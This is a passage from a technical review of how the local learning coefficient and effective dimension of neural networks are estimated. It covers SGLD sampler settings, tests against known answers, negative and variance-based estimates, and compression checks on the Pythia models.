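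In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) reach a similar rule through data compression. Suppose a sender transmits a dataset by sending a model's parameters, rounded to some tolerance, and then the data encoded with that model. A tighter tolerance shortens the encoded data but lengthens the description of the parameters. The best tolerance on the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because a tighter one would distinguish between models that can't be told apart using n observations.

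**Loss tolerance.** A researcher can instead decide how large an increase in loss, ε, is acceptable when the parameters move a distance R. Moving that far along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ raises the loss by ½μR², which exceeds ε when μ is greater than 2ε/R², so 2ε/R² is the natural value of α. Ji and colleagues, for example, allowed the predictions to change by at most 0.02 nats and each weight matrix to move by at most half its typical size. Maddox and colleagues moved the parameters of a 2,181-parameter classifier a distance of about 10, half the length of its parameter vector, within the span of its 500 flattest eigenvectors. Every point kept its predicted label, whereas a move of 0.1 along the three sharpest eigenvectors shifted the decision boundary substantially. They note that the loss would eventually rise along the flat directions too.

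This cutoff applies to one direction at a time, so moving along many flat directions at once can still raise the loss by far more than ε.

Rounding every weight to a multiple of Δ moves the parameters by about Δ/√12 along each eigenvector, so the number format can determine the distance R. This rounding raises the loss by an average of Δ²/24 times the sum of the eigenvalues, which is about 0.017 nats for the uniform spectrum with a spacing of 0.02. The precision of the measurement also limits how small α can usefully be. If rounding errors in the eigenvalues are around 0.01, as they could be for the 70-billion-parameter model, an effective dimension at α = 10⁻⁶ would mostly reflect those errors.

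### The intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning

The claim that a language model has only a few hundred effective parameters is usually based on a different quantity, intrinsic dimension. To measure it, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, trained a network only within a random subspace through its random starting weights, and increased the subspace's dimension until the network reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training. A digit classifier with 199,210 parameters needed about 750 dimensions.

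One of their examples shows why this resembles an effective dimension. The model has 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100, and the loss penalizes each group whose sum differs from its target. These ten constraints leave a 990-dimensional plane of solutions, which a random ten-dimensional subspace almost surely meets. The Hessian has ten nonzero eigenvalues, so the effective dimension at a small cutoff is also ten, and λ is 5.

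The quantities differ when the solutions don't form an infinite plane. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest dimension at which a random plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. In a model with two parameters, if the solutions form an infinite line, a random line almost surely crosses it, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. If they form only a segment of that line, a random line can miss it, so the intrinsic dimension is 2. λ and the Hessian at any interior point of the segment are the same as before, because they depend only on the landscape near that point, while intrinsic dimension depends on the whole set of solutions.

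In practice, the required dimension also depends on the starting point. According to *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026), it depends on the curvatures, the loss tolerance, and both the distance and the direction from the start to the solution. If the start differs from a solution only along flat directions, its loss is already low and no training is needed. The performance threshold also matters. When Li and colleagues required full performance instead of 90%, the dimension they measured varied widely and could come close to the total number of parameters.

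Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, started from pretrained weights instead of random ones. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model with about 335 million parameters, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Training 207 numbers was enough to reach 90% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. Most of those numbers were coordinates in a random subspace, and the rest rescaled the update in each layer. Without the rescaling, it took 322 numbers. The 90% threshold is lenient. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, the restricted version only has to reach 76.5%, and guessing gets about half the answers right.

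This result implies that many weight settings near the pretrained one are good enough for the new task. It doesn't imply that the pretrained model uses only 207 parameters, since all the others stay in place and account for most of its performance. The intrinsic dimension can be far smaller than the pretrained model's effective dimension. Suppose the pretraining loss is the sum of the squares of a billion weights. Its minimum is at zero, every curvature is 2, and there is no degeneracy. If fine-tuning then requires only that the weights add up to 1, moving them along a single random direction is almost surely enough. The intrinsic dimension is 1, while the pretrained model's effective dimension is close to a billion for any cutoff well below 2. Urdshals and colleagues also call the relation between the two quantities unclear.

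Aghajanyan and colleagues also found that intrinsic dimension fell throughout the pretraining of a smaller RoBERTa model and tended to be lower for larger models. Neither trend shows that the pretraining loss became more degenerate, because pretraining may just have moved the weights closer to solutions of the later tasks.

The effective dimension also depends on the training method. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adjusted a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using only 13 trainable parameters. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, the model solved 91% of a set of school maths problems. With supervised training on written solutions, it solved 83%, and matching the reinforcement learning result took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger. The paper gives the model's score before either kind of training as 76% in the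 text but 88.2% in the results table, so reinforcement learning added either 15 points or less than four. Both methods started from the same pretrained weights, so the pretrained model alone can't explain the difference between them.

### The effective dimension of the output

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) applies the formula for N(α) to a different matrix. A language model scores each token by taking the dot product of its final hidden vector with that token's read-out vector. For a given context, this matrix is the covariance of the read-out vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities. Its eigenvalues measure how much the prediction changes when the final hidden vector moves, not when the parameters move. If the model is certain of the next token, the covariance and the effective dimension are both zero, regardless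 of how many parameters the model has.

Picozzi found that these eigenvalues fall roughly as one over their rank between ranks 2 and 80 in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This spectrum has no obvious gap either, so its effective dimension needs a stated cutoff. Picozzi predicted the eigenvalues using only the token probabilities and the lengths of the centred read-out vectors, typically to within a factor of 1.15 to 1.23 in nine models.

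The count for a single context can't exceed the length of the hidden vector, which is 2,048 in Pythia-1B. Each further context can constrain other directions in parameter space, so a small output dimension doesn't usefully limit the effective dimension of the whole model.

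## Estimating the local learning coefficient by sampling

The standard estimator of λ, used in the previous section, comes from Lau and colleagues:

λ̂ = nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w*)),

where E is the average over parameters w drawn near the checkpoint w*. The inverse temperature nβ favours draws with low loss, and the localization strength γ pulls them towards w*. The average has an exact formula if the loss is quadratic. For a real model, researchers have to simulate the draws, and the result depends on the settings of the simulation.

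### From an average loss to an exponent

Suppose the low-loss volume follows the law V(ε) = cε^λ. The parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by between ε and ε + dε then fill a volume of cλε^(λ−1)dε. Leaving out the pull towards the checkpoint, each of them has a weight proportional to exp(−nβε), so their average excess loss is

∫ε^λ exp(−nβε)dε ÷ ∫ε^(λ−1) exp(−nβε)dε = λ/(nβ).

Parameters with higher loss get less weight but fill more volume, so the faster the volume grows with ε, the higher the average loss. Multiplying the average excess over the loss at the minimum by nβ gives λ. The constant c, which reflects the breadth of the basin, cancels, so the estimator can in principle measure the exponent independently of breadth.

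This holds in the limit of large nβ, and convergence can be very slow when the multiplicity m is above 1. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) works out the average for u²v², the cross-shaped example with λ = ½ and m = 2. At nβ = 10,000 and γ = ¼, even perfect sampling gives 0.43 instead of 0.5. The error shrinks like 1/log(nβ), so halving it would take an nβ more than a million times larger.

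Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n, based on a theorem by Watanabe. At that temperature, the average of n times the loss has the same two leading terms as the free energy, including λ log n, so sampling at one temperature is enough to estimate λ. For a million observations, nβ is about 72,000. The theorem assumes that the parameters stay inside a bounded region, but the Gaussian pull only makes distant parameters unlikely. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the pull doesn't change the exponent under suitable conditions on γ, but they don't know those conditions.

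### Running the sampler

The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise to gradient steps. A researcher using it does the following:

1. Choose nβ, γ, a step size s, a batch size B and a chain length T.
2. Start at the checkpoint w*.
3. At each step, compute the loss and its gradient on a random batch. Move w by −(s/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)], and add Gaussian noise of variance s to every parameter.
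4. Discard the burn-in, which is the early part of the chain where the loss is still rising.
5. Average the remaining batch losses, subtract L(w*) and multiply by nβ.
6. Repeat with fresh random numbers and average over the chains.

The noise spreads the parameters out and the gradient pushes them back. If the steps are small and the chain is long, the parameters settle into the distribution that the estimator averages over. Each step takes about as much compute as a training step.

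The step size matters most in practice, according to Lau and colleagues. We can see why in a model with one parameter and loss ½u², where λ is ½ and the ideal estimate is 0.495 for nβ = 100 and γ = 1. The table gives the estimate that exact gradients would produce, on average, at the end of a 1,000-step chain.

| Step size s | Expected λ̂ |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.05 |
| 0.00001 | 0.31 |
| 0.0001 | 0.50 |
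| 0.001 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 0.66 |
| 0.03 | 2.04 |
| 0.04 | Diverges |

With the smallest steps, the chain ends before the parameter has spread out. Large steps overshoot the minimum, which widens the spread. Once s(nβh + γ) exceeds 4, where h is the curvature, each step overshoots by more than the last and the loss grows without bound.

In a real model, the sampler has to use one step size for every direction. The sharpest direction limits how large a stable step can be, so the sampler takes a long time to spread out along weakly curved directions. If a direction has a millionth of the largest curvature, the sampler needs at least about 250,000 steps to spread out along it.

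The other settings can also be too high or too low. The loss trace, a plot of the loss at each step of the chain, shows some of these problems.

| Setting | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | λ̂ is too small, and the trace is still climbing at the end | λ̂ is too large, and the trace spikes or overflows |
| Chain length | Same as a step size that is too low | Wasted compute, and more time to escape to a region of lower loss |
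| nβ | Weak curvatures hardly count, and the trace settles far above its starting value | Any slope at the checkpoint lowers λ̂ sharply, and the trace can settle below its starting value |
| γ | The draws leave the neighbourhood, and the trace drifts or falls below its start | λ̂ is too small, but the trace is flat and looks healthy |
| Batch size | Gradient noise widens the spread and raises λ̂, and the trace is jagged | Wasted compute |

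To catch steps that are too large, Lau and colleagues borrow a check from a slower sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which accepts each step with a probability that falls as numerical error grows. They compute this probability without acting on it and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. If the average is lower, the steps should be smaller (their appendix reverses this advice by mistake). They also recommend extending each chain until its trace is flat, because even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. In their tests on networks with known λ, they discarded the first 90% of each chain.

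At equilibrium the loss is λ̂/(nβ) above its starting value, so nβ determines how far it rises. If λ̂ is 1,000, the rise is 10 nats at nβ = 100, which would ruin any language model, and 0.014 nats at nβ = 72,000.

Choosing γ is harder. If only the pull limited it, a parameter would spread to a distance of about 1/√γ along a flat direction. For γ = 1 that distance is 1, perhaps 50 times the size of a typical weight. Ji and colleagues object that draws under the usual settings change the model's predictions. But the noise also needs time to move the parameters a distance of 1/√γ. After T steps it has spread them by at most about √(sT).

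In Lau and colleagues' tests on networks of about 100 million parameters, the step size s was 2 × 10⁻⁸ and the chain length T was 50,000, so the spread could reach only 0.03. Over a chain that short, the pull, with γ = 1, had almost no effect, and the chain's length kept the draws local. The length also limited which curvatures the sampling could detect, because the chain reaches equilibrium only along directions whose curvature is above roughly 1/(s·nβ·T). Here that threshold is 0.014, a thousand times higher than the cutoff γ/(nβ) from the previous section. Readers therefore need the step size and chain length, as well as γ and nβ, to know the resolution of a paper's estimates.

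Batch noise matters when it is comparable to the noise that SGLD adds on purpose. If the gradient on a single observation has variance C along some direction, the ratio of batch noise variance to added noise variance is s(nβ)²C/(4B). Lau and colleagues found that, on a small ReLU network, SGLD with batches of 32 agreed with the Metropolis-adjusted algorithm using all the data, for datasets of 100 to 100,000 observations. However, the network itself had generated the labels without noise, so at the true parameters it fits every observation perfectly and C is zero. Text is never fully predictable, so C stays positive in a language model.

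### Tests against known answers

The main test uses deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn with nothing nonlinear in between. Such a network computes only a linear map, but a great many weight settings give the same map. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the smallest λ among the global minima. Take two layers of width 100, which have 20,000 parameters, and a target map whose output spans r dimensions. If 100 − r is even, the formula reduces to

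λ = ½r(200 − r) + ⅜(100 − r)².

This gives 5,000 for r = 100, 4,687.5 for r = 50 and 3,750 for r = 0, all far below d/2 = 10,000.

Lau and colleagues generated random networks with roughly 1,000 to 100 million parameters and up to 40 hidden layers. The estimates followed Aoyagi's theoretical values closely across this range, both at the true parameters and at parameters found by training. Some chains diverged, and each size of network needed its own step size. The comparison was also flawed because Aoyagi's value is the minimum λ over all global minima, and λ at a randomly generated global minimum can be higher.

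Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this flaw by constructing minima whose exact λ they could calculate. Some were special minima, which have the lowest λ possible for the network, and others were generic minima, which are usually less degenerate. Calculating λ exactly for generic minima becomes infeasible as networks grow, so they used networks with only about 10,000 parameters for those and up to about 100 million for the special minima.

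They compared plain SGLD with two samplers that carry momentum from step to step (SGHMC and SGNHT) and two that adapt each parameter's step size to its recent gradients (RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD). At special minima of large networks, the adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and their estimates varied less. Plain SGLD came close to the right average only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its chains diverged.

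The samplers ranked differently on the small networks. Both adaptive samplers systematically overestimated λ at generic minima, while plain SGLD was accurate. At special minima, plain SGLD underestimated λ, and larger steps mostly caused more chains to fail. The momentum samplers did best overall.

Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates. One possible cause is that their adaptive samplers take smaller steps where gradients are large but omit the correction term that exact sampling would then need. A chain that moves slowly through steep regions spends too much time there, which raises the average loss. That would explain why the estimates are too high, but not why the error is smaller at special minima.

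### Why transformers may be harder

Deep linear networks are an easy case in at least two respects. The first is that their Hessian spectrum has a gap. Hitchcock and Hoogland limit how much the weight matrices can stretch or shrink their inputs. These limits imply that, for inputs of variance 1, every nonzero Hessian eigenvalue at the networks' minima is at least 0.036. A sampler can therefore separate the directions that matter from those that don't without resolving very small curvatures. The spectra of language models seem to fall off gradually, so a sampler that passes the benchmark could still miss most of their weak directions.

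The second concerns higher-order degeneracy. In a deep linear network, λ always equals half the codimension of the set of minima, which is the number of parameters minus the dimension of that set. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that in general half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. For example, the loss u² + v⁴ has a single minimum, of codimension 2, but the loss has a λ of ¾ rather than 1. Deep linear networks therefore can't test whether a sampler correctly counts a quartic direction as ¼, which it must do to distinguish true degeneracy from small curvature.

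SGLD has no theoretical guarantee of converging here either. Convergence proofs generally assume that the gradient grows at most in proportion to distance, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that this assumption fails for deep linear networks with more than one layer. For example, the loss u⁴ has gradient 4u³, so a gradient step multiplies u by 1 − 2s·nβ·u². Beyond a distance of 1/√(s·nβ) from the minimum, each step lands farther out than the last, so a chain gives sensible results only as long as it never goes that far. According to Hitchcock and Hoogland, what determines the region a chain explores is a central question in explaining why these samplers work at all.

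The estimator was also tested on one attention head of a small four-layer transformer, where the true λ is unknown. RMSPropSGLD's estimates followed similar curves over training at several step sizes, and plain SGLD's did not. When the steps were too large, RMSPropSGLD failed visibly by returning invalid numbers, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong ones. This is a good reason to prefer RMSPropSGLD, but agreement between step sizes doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

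### Negative estimates

λ is never negative, but λ̂ can be. Suppose the loss is L = ½(u − b)² with b = 0.2, and the checkpoint is at u = 0, slightly short of the minimum. At the minimum, λ is ½. With nβ = 100 and γ = 1, the draws follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0.198 and variance 1/101. Their average loss is 0.00495, compared with 0.02 at the checkpoint, so

λ̂ = 100 × (0.00495 − 0.02) ≈ −1.5.

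The spread of the draws around the minimum contributes 0.495, which is nearly correct. But the loss is 0.02 lower at the minimum than at the checkpoint, and this difference, multiplied by nβ, contributes −2.

A negative estimate is at least obviously wrong. At b = 0.1 the estimate is about zero, as though the loss were constant, and at b = 0.05 it is 0.37, which would look reasonable. The problem gets worse with size because nβ is usually larger. If λ is 1,000 and nβ is 72,000, the estimate would be zero for a checkpoint only 0.014 nats above a minimum that the sampler can reach.

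Increasing γ doesn't solve this. In the example with b = 0.2, the estimate is −1.25 at γ = 100 and −0.03 at γ = 10,000, and it stays negative however large γ becomes. Lau and colleagues also suggest smaller steps or shorter chains, which keep the sampler from reaching the lower loss but don't correct the baseline. In their experiments on image classifiers, they removed the few negative or divergent estimates by hand.

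Cai gives the formula λ̂ = −(nβ)²|g|²/γ for a linear loss with gradient g. The effect was large in five small networks that Cai trained to classify handwritten digits. After one pass through the data, their average λ̂ was −3,161, and it became positive only after the eighth pass.

### Estimating λ from the variance of the loss

Under the volume law, the excess loss of the draws has mean λ/(nβ) and variance λ/(nβ)², so either can be used to estimate λ. In 2019 Toru Imai proposed multiplying the variance of the loss by (nβ)². Adding a constant to every loss doesn't change the variance, so this method doesn't need the baseline L(w*), and a baseline that is too high can't make it fail.

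Researchers usually evaluate the loss on batches, and differences between batches inflate the variance. Cai's method, SIVE, corrects for this by evaluating several fresh batches at each set of parameters the chain visits. The losses at each set differ only because of batch noise, so SIVE uses their spread to calculate how much to subtract. In a test on the loss u², where λ is ½, noise inflated the raw variance estimate to 6.83. SIVE reduced it to 0.58, close to the 0.55 expected at that step size.

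The results for the digit classifiers show how much the choice of statistic matters:

| Passes through the data | λ̂ | Raw variance estimate | SIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 559 | 228 |

At 40 passes, batch noise accounted for 77.5% of the raw variance estimate. In all five networks, the raw estimate fell between 40 and 100 passes, while SIVE rose.

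SIVE corrects only for noise in evaluating the loss, not for steps that are too large, chains that are too short, noise in the sampler's gradients or the effect of a slope. On a pure slope, the variance estimate is +(nβ)²|g|²/γ, the same size as the error in λ̂ but with the opposite sign. The high SIVE value after one pass may therefore reflect the slope more than the curvature. When Cai removed the part of the loss that varies linearly with the parameters, the later fall and rise in SIVE did not persist. Cai therefore presents SIVE as a diagnostic that depends on the localization strength. The only neural networks Cai tested were these digit classifiers.

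### Comparisons at fixed settings

Researchers who use the estimator often reply that they don't need the absolute value. If the settings stay fixed, the same distortions affect every checkpoint, and a change in λ̂ can still reflect a change in the landscape. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* explicitly takes this position, fixing the settings because the estimator is sensitive to them and treating the scale of λ̂ as arbitrary. This is wise given its settings of nβ = 30, γ = 5, s = 0.0001 and 700 steps per chain. By the estimate given earlier, chains of this length don't reach equilibrium along directions with curvature below about 0.5, so doubling the step size would nearly double what the weakest directions contribute to λ̂.

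Some of the evidence supports the reply. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with different optimizer settings, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower estimated local learning coefficient (λ̂) and higher test accuracy. As they had predicted, a method designed to seek regions of low free energy also found solutions with lower λ̂ than ordinary training did. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues found that λ̂ rose sharply when an agent in a simple gridworld switched to a better policy.

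Hitchcock and Hoogland tested the reply by checking how often the estimates for two networks were in the right order. The adaptive samplers got the order right even at step sizes too small for accurate values. But the networks differed in width and depth, so their true λ values could be very far apart, and ranking neighbouring checkpoints of one model is harder.

The grokking paper's own test is also weaker than it looks. For a network with K hidden units that learns addition modulo p, the paper's theory predicts λ = ½K(3p − 1) at the end of training, and the estimates did grow linearly with both K and p. But the network has 3Kp parameters, so the prediction is almost exactly half the parameter count, and any statistic proportional to that count would also have grown linearly with both.

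Comparisons at fixed settings are most trustworthy when the checkpoints come from the same model, the loss and text stay the same, each checkpoint is close to a minimum, and every chain has reached equilibrium. Even then, the ranking can depend on the cutoff. This can happen if, for example, one checkpoint has 1,000 directions of curvature 1, another has 100 directions of curvature 100 and 10,000 of curvature 0.001, and all other directions are exactly flat.

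| Cutoff γ/(nβ) | λ̂, first checkpoint | λ̂, second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 455 | 99 |
| 0.00001 | 500 | 5,000 |

The first checkpoint looks more complex than the second at the coarse cutoff and less complex at the fine one. Both estimates are correct for their settings, but only the second row gives the true order of λ.

Comparisons also fail when the distortion changes during training. The slope at the checkpoint is usually largest early on, so λ̂ can rise just because the model is approaching a minimum. Changes in the scale of the weights can have a similar effect. Lau and colleagues rescaled two layers of a ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude without changing what the network computed. The estimates stayed constant, but only because the researchers adjusted the sampler's steps by hand to match each rescaling. The sampler's error can change too. In Hitchcock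 and Hoogland's small networks, plain SGLD underestimated λ at the more degenerate minima, and the adaptive samplers overestimated it mainly at the less degenerate ones. Either error would exaggerate the drop in λ if a model moved from a less degenerate minimum to a more degenerate one.

Repeating the comparison at other settings can expose some of these failures. Cai did this at four localization strengths, measuring how the estimates changed between 40 and 100 passes through the data. The raw variance estimate fell by 346 at the strongest localization and rose by 76 at the weakest. SIVE rose on average at all four strengths, by 5 to 101.

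## LLC estimates for the Pythia models and the check by compression

Urdshals and colleagues ran the sampler on nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then checked the estimates without sampling, by compressing the same checkpoints until the loss rose by a set amount. A more degenerate model should tolerate more compression, because more of the changes compression makes to its weights have no effect on the loss.

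The LLC estimates cover checkpoints from steps 2,000 to 90,000 of training. They exclude later checkpoints because the original runs seemed to become unstable. The settings were nβ = 30 and γ = 300, with batches of 32 texts of 2,048 tokens from the Pile. Each estimate used four chains, with 200 steps per chain for models below a billion parameters and 100 for the others. One estimate for Pythia-6.9B took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU. The estimates were in the hundreds, both for models with millions of parameters and for models with billions.

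### If the estimates were λ

For Pythia-1B, d/2 is 506 million. A λ of 300 would be less than a millionth of that, and the model would be about as complex as a regular model with 600 parameters. After 100 billion tokens, the λ log n term in the free-energy formula would be 7,600 nats, or 1.4 kilobytes. The formula's remainder could be much larger, so such a small λ isn't strictly impossible. But the largest model has nearly 500 times as many parameters as the smallest and predicts text much better, so it would be surprising if their complexities were of the same order of magnitude. Urdshals and colleagues themselves call the values unrealistic for large networks.

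### What the sampler could resolve

On a quadratic loss, λ̂ is half the effective dimension at the cutoff γ/(nβ). The cutoff here is 300/30 = 10, so a direction with curvature 10 adds ¼ to λ̂ instead of ½, and one with curvature 0.01 adds 0.0005. If every curvature in a billion-parameter model were 10⁻⁵, λ would be 500 million, but perfect sampling at these settings would give an estimate of 500. Estimates in the hundreds are therefore compatible with no degeneracy.

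The chains for the larger models were also shorter and used smaller steps, which makes the resolution even coarser. The last two columns of the table show what plain SGLD would do on a quadratic loss by the end of one chain.

| Model | d/2 | Step size | Steps | Curvature that adds ¼ | Spread along a flat direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 7 million | 10⁻³ | 200 | 8 | 0.060 |
| Pythia-31M | 15 million | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 200 | 9 | 0.058 |
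| Pythia-70M | 35 million | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 200 | 9 | 0.058 |
| Pythia-160M | 81 million | 10⁻⁴ | 200 | 10 | 0.058 |
| Pythia-410M | 203 million | 10⁻⁴ | 200 | 10 | 0.058 |
| Pythia-1B | 506 million | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 13 | 0.045 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 707 million | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 13 | 0.045 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.39 billion | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 28 | 0.029 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.43 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 82 | 0.017 |

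A chain that ran long enough would spread by 1/√γ ≈ 0.058 along a flat direction, which is nearly three times the size of a typical weight if that size is about 0.02. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the chain ends before the weights have moved that far. A direction in that model needs about eight times the curvature to contribute as much to λ̂ as one in Pythia-410M. Comparing λ̂ between model sizes is therefore unsafe, and Urdshals and colleagues compare only checkpoints of the same model.

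The estimates come from a preconditioned sampler similar to RMSPropSGLD, which changes these figures. The sampler multiplies each parameter's step and noise variance by a factor G that adapts to recent gradients. If it also rescales the pull towards the checkpoint, and G stays nearly constant, then G cancels at equilibrium. The cutoff is still 10 and the spread still 0.058, but the sampler reaches equilibrium sooner. With G = 10, for example, the figures for Pythia-6.9B would match those for Pythia-1B. If the sampler doesn't rescale the pull, each parameter has its own cutoff, 10/G, and spread, 0.058√G.

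The preconditioner G has to be small along sharp directions. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, estimated the Hessian spectrum of Pythia-70M on 1% of the Pile and found eigenvalues up to roughly 20,000. At the step size for that model, plain SGLD is unstable wherever the curvature exceeds about 430. Either G shrinks the steps along the sharpest directions more than fortyfold, or the chain soon leaves the region where the quadratic approximation holds. The best evidence that such a sampler works comes from the deep linear networks of Hitchcock and Hoogland, which had up to about 100 million parameters, roughly one-seventieth as many as Pythia-6.9B.

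### How bad the sampled models are

The definition of λ̂ implies that the average loss of the draws is λ̂/30 nats above the checkpoint's loss. An estimate of 100 means a rise of 3.3 nats, so the average draw gives the correct token about 1/28 of the probability that the checkpoint gives it. An estimate of 300 means a rise of 10 nats. Guessing uniformly among Pythia's 50,304 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so draws with that large a rise can hardly predict text.

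This could also explain why the estimates are so similar across sizes. If the checkpoint has a loss of 2.5 nats and the draws average about 10.8, the loss from uniform guessing, then λ̂ is 30 × (10.8 − 2.5) ≈ 250, regardless of the number of parameters. Training would then raise λ̂ by 30 for every nat it took off the checkpoint's loss, even if degeneracy stayed the same. Draws can do worse than uniform guessing if they assign very low probability to the correct tokens, so 250 isn't a strict limit. Publishing the average loss of the draws next to each estimate would show how much this matters.

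An advantage of these settings is that unfinished training is unlikely to distort the estimates much through the gradient. By Cai's formula, a gradient g at the checkpoint lowers λ̂ by (nβ)²|g|²/γ, which is 3|g|² here, so even a gradient of length 1 would lower the estimate by only 3.

Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence theory for SGLD doesn't cover all neural networks, and that the estimates depend on the inverse temperature β for reasons nobody fully understands, although in one recent proof the inverse temperature acts as a resolution setting. The only value of β with a theoretical justification, 1/log n, didn't give them stable estimates. They therefore rely on the hypothesis that, at fixed settings, the dependence on β doesn't confound comparisons between checkpoints of one model. They also call the assumption that observations are independent a severe weakness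 for language, though they consider it reasonable to treat each chunk of pretraining text as one observation.

### From the exponent to bits

Storing each weight to the nearest multiple of Δ divides parameter space into cells of volume Δ^d. To keep the loss within ε of its minimum, the cell around the trained weights should fit inside the low-loss region, whose volume is about ε^λ. Urdshals and colleagues set the two volumes equal, which gives Δ = ε^(λ/d). A spacing of Δ takes log₂(1/Δ) bits per parameter, so

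bits per parameter ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

Each halving of the tolerance requires an extra half a bit per parameter in a regular model, where λ = d/2, but almost no extra bits in a highly degenerate one.

At ε = 0.5 the logarithm is 1, so the formula predicts λ/d bits per parameter. For a model with a billion parameters and a λ of 300, that is 300 bits in total. Real quantization needs at least about one bit per weight, which is millions of times more.

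Part of the gap arises because the formula drops the constant c from the volume law, V(ε) ~ cε^λ. With c restored, the total number of bits is λ log₂(1/ε) − log₂ c. The constant depends on the curvatures and the units of the weights, and at a tolerance as loose as 0.5, the log₂ c term can easily be larger in magnitude than the λ term.

Equal volumes also don't guarantee that the cell fits. The losses u² + v² and 10,000u² + 0.0001v² have low-loss regions of equal area, but the second region is 100 times narrower along u. A grid with the same spacing for both weights has to be fine enough for u, so the second loss needs log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 more bits per weight, even for v. Urdshals and colleagues call the volume condition a surrogate for the requirement that the cell fits.

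### Quantization and the other tests

In the main experiment, Urdshals and colleagues rounded all weights to evenly spaced values between −m and m, including zero, and clipped any weights outside that range. They chose m to keep the loss as low as possible. For each checkpoint, they then found the critical n_q, the smallest number of intervals that kept the rise in loss within 0.5 nats. They picked this tolerance because the loss curves bend sharply near it. The tolerance is generous, since a rise that large cuts the probability of the correct token by about 40% on average.

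The critical n_q rose with λ̂. In each Pythia model, a straight line fitted the relationship over a range of checkpoints with an R² of at least 0.98 (an R² of 1 would be an exact fit). The fits excluded checkpoints outside those ranges. Other tolerances gave curves of a similar shape.

However, the formula makes the number of bits, log₂ n_q, proportional to λ, so n_q should grow exponentially with λ rather than linearly. An exponential curve is hard to tell from a straight line if n_q changes little over the fitted range.

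They also tried several other ways of damaging or compressing the models:

| Change to the model | Relation to λ̂ |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with clipping | Critical n_q rises, with R² of at least 0.98 over selected ranges |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Critical n_q rises, but straight lines fit less well |
| Factorization of weight matrices | The share of parameters needed mostly rises, but levels off late in Pythia-6.9B |
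| Noise proportional to each weight | Tolerable noise mostly falls, as expected |
| Noise of the same size for every weight | No simple relation |
| Removal of attention heads | Loss curves too rugged to compare |

Factorization replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones, keeping only its largest singular values. Urdshals and colleagues factorized some of the layers, but never the first, the last or two in a row. In the main runs they also left out the two tables that map tokens to vectors and back. These tables hold 92% of the parameters of Pythia-14M and 73% of those of Pythia-70M, so the share of parameters kept could hardly change in the smallest models. Late in training, the loss curve for Pythia-6.9B bent where the loss had risen by 1 to 1.5 nats, and they suggest this may be why the relationship levelled off at a tolerance of 0.5.

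Pruning meant setting the weight matrices of randomly chosen attention heads to zero and retraining the rest of the model for 1,000 steps. Retraining lets other weights compensate for the missing heads, so the result measures both how well the model can recover and how flat the loss landscape was before pruning.

The test with noise of uniform size showed no simple relation between λ̂ and the noise a model can tolerate. This result is the hardest to explain, because that test is the closest to what the sampler does. On a quadratic loss, noise of size σ raises the loss by ½σ²Tr(H), where Tr(H) is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. If nearly all the curvatures are well below the cutoff of 10, λ̂ is about Tr(H)/20, so a fourfold increase in λ̂ should halve the noise that the model can tolerate.

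Urdshals and colleagues suggest that the changing size of the weights during training interferes with the comparison. But γ also sets a distance that doesn't depend on the size of the weights, so growing weights should affect λ̂ in much the same way. The preconditioner may account for some of the mismatch, because it lets the sampler move some weights further than others. Sharp directions could account for more of it, since each adds at most ½ to λ̂ but raises the loss under noise in proportion to its curvature.

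### Two curves that both rise

λ̂ rose with the training step in most of the models, and so did the critical n_q. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting n_q against the step gives curves much like those against λ̂. A fit across checkpoints may therefore show only that both quantities grow as training proceeds.

A high R² is weak evidence here. At training steps 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000, a straight line fits the logarithm of the step against its cube root with an R² of 0.98, although neither quantity contains any information about a model. Choosing the range of checkpoints after seeing the curves makes a good fit even easier to get.

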